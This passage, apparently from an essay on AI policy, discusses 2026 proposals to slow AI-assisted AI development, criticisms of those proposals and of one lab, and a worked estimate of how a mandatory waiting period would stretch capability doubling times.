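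In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 people at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Heilbroner predicted in 1967 that technology would seem like an outside force until the public had much more control over it. The signers were asking for some of that control, which suggests they don't think it exists yet.

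In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

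Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones, but the waiting period and the power to block training would mainly affect companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. A harder problem is that American law doesn't bind developers in China, so a long delay would need either an international agreement or a lead large enough that American developers could lose part of it and still be ahead.

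A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the organisers also pointed to its decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Under Dafoe's theory, we would expect a company to support limits on everyone but avoid promising to stop alone. We would also see this behaviour if Anthropic wanted a reputation for caution without giving anything up, and we can't tell from its public statements which explanation is right.

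If Amodei's waiting period became law and applied to everyone, it could change the trend much more than OpenAI's pauses did. Suppose each generation of models takes 180 days and helps to build the next, and all progress stops during a 75-day wait. Each generation would then take 255 days, and a doubling time of 131 days would become about 186. Over two years, time horizons would grow about 15-fold instead of 48-fold. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. In this example, someone who ignored the law would still predict the right direction, but would overestimate the time horizon after two years by a factor of three.
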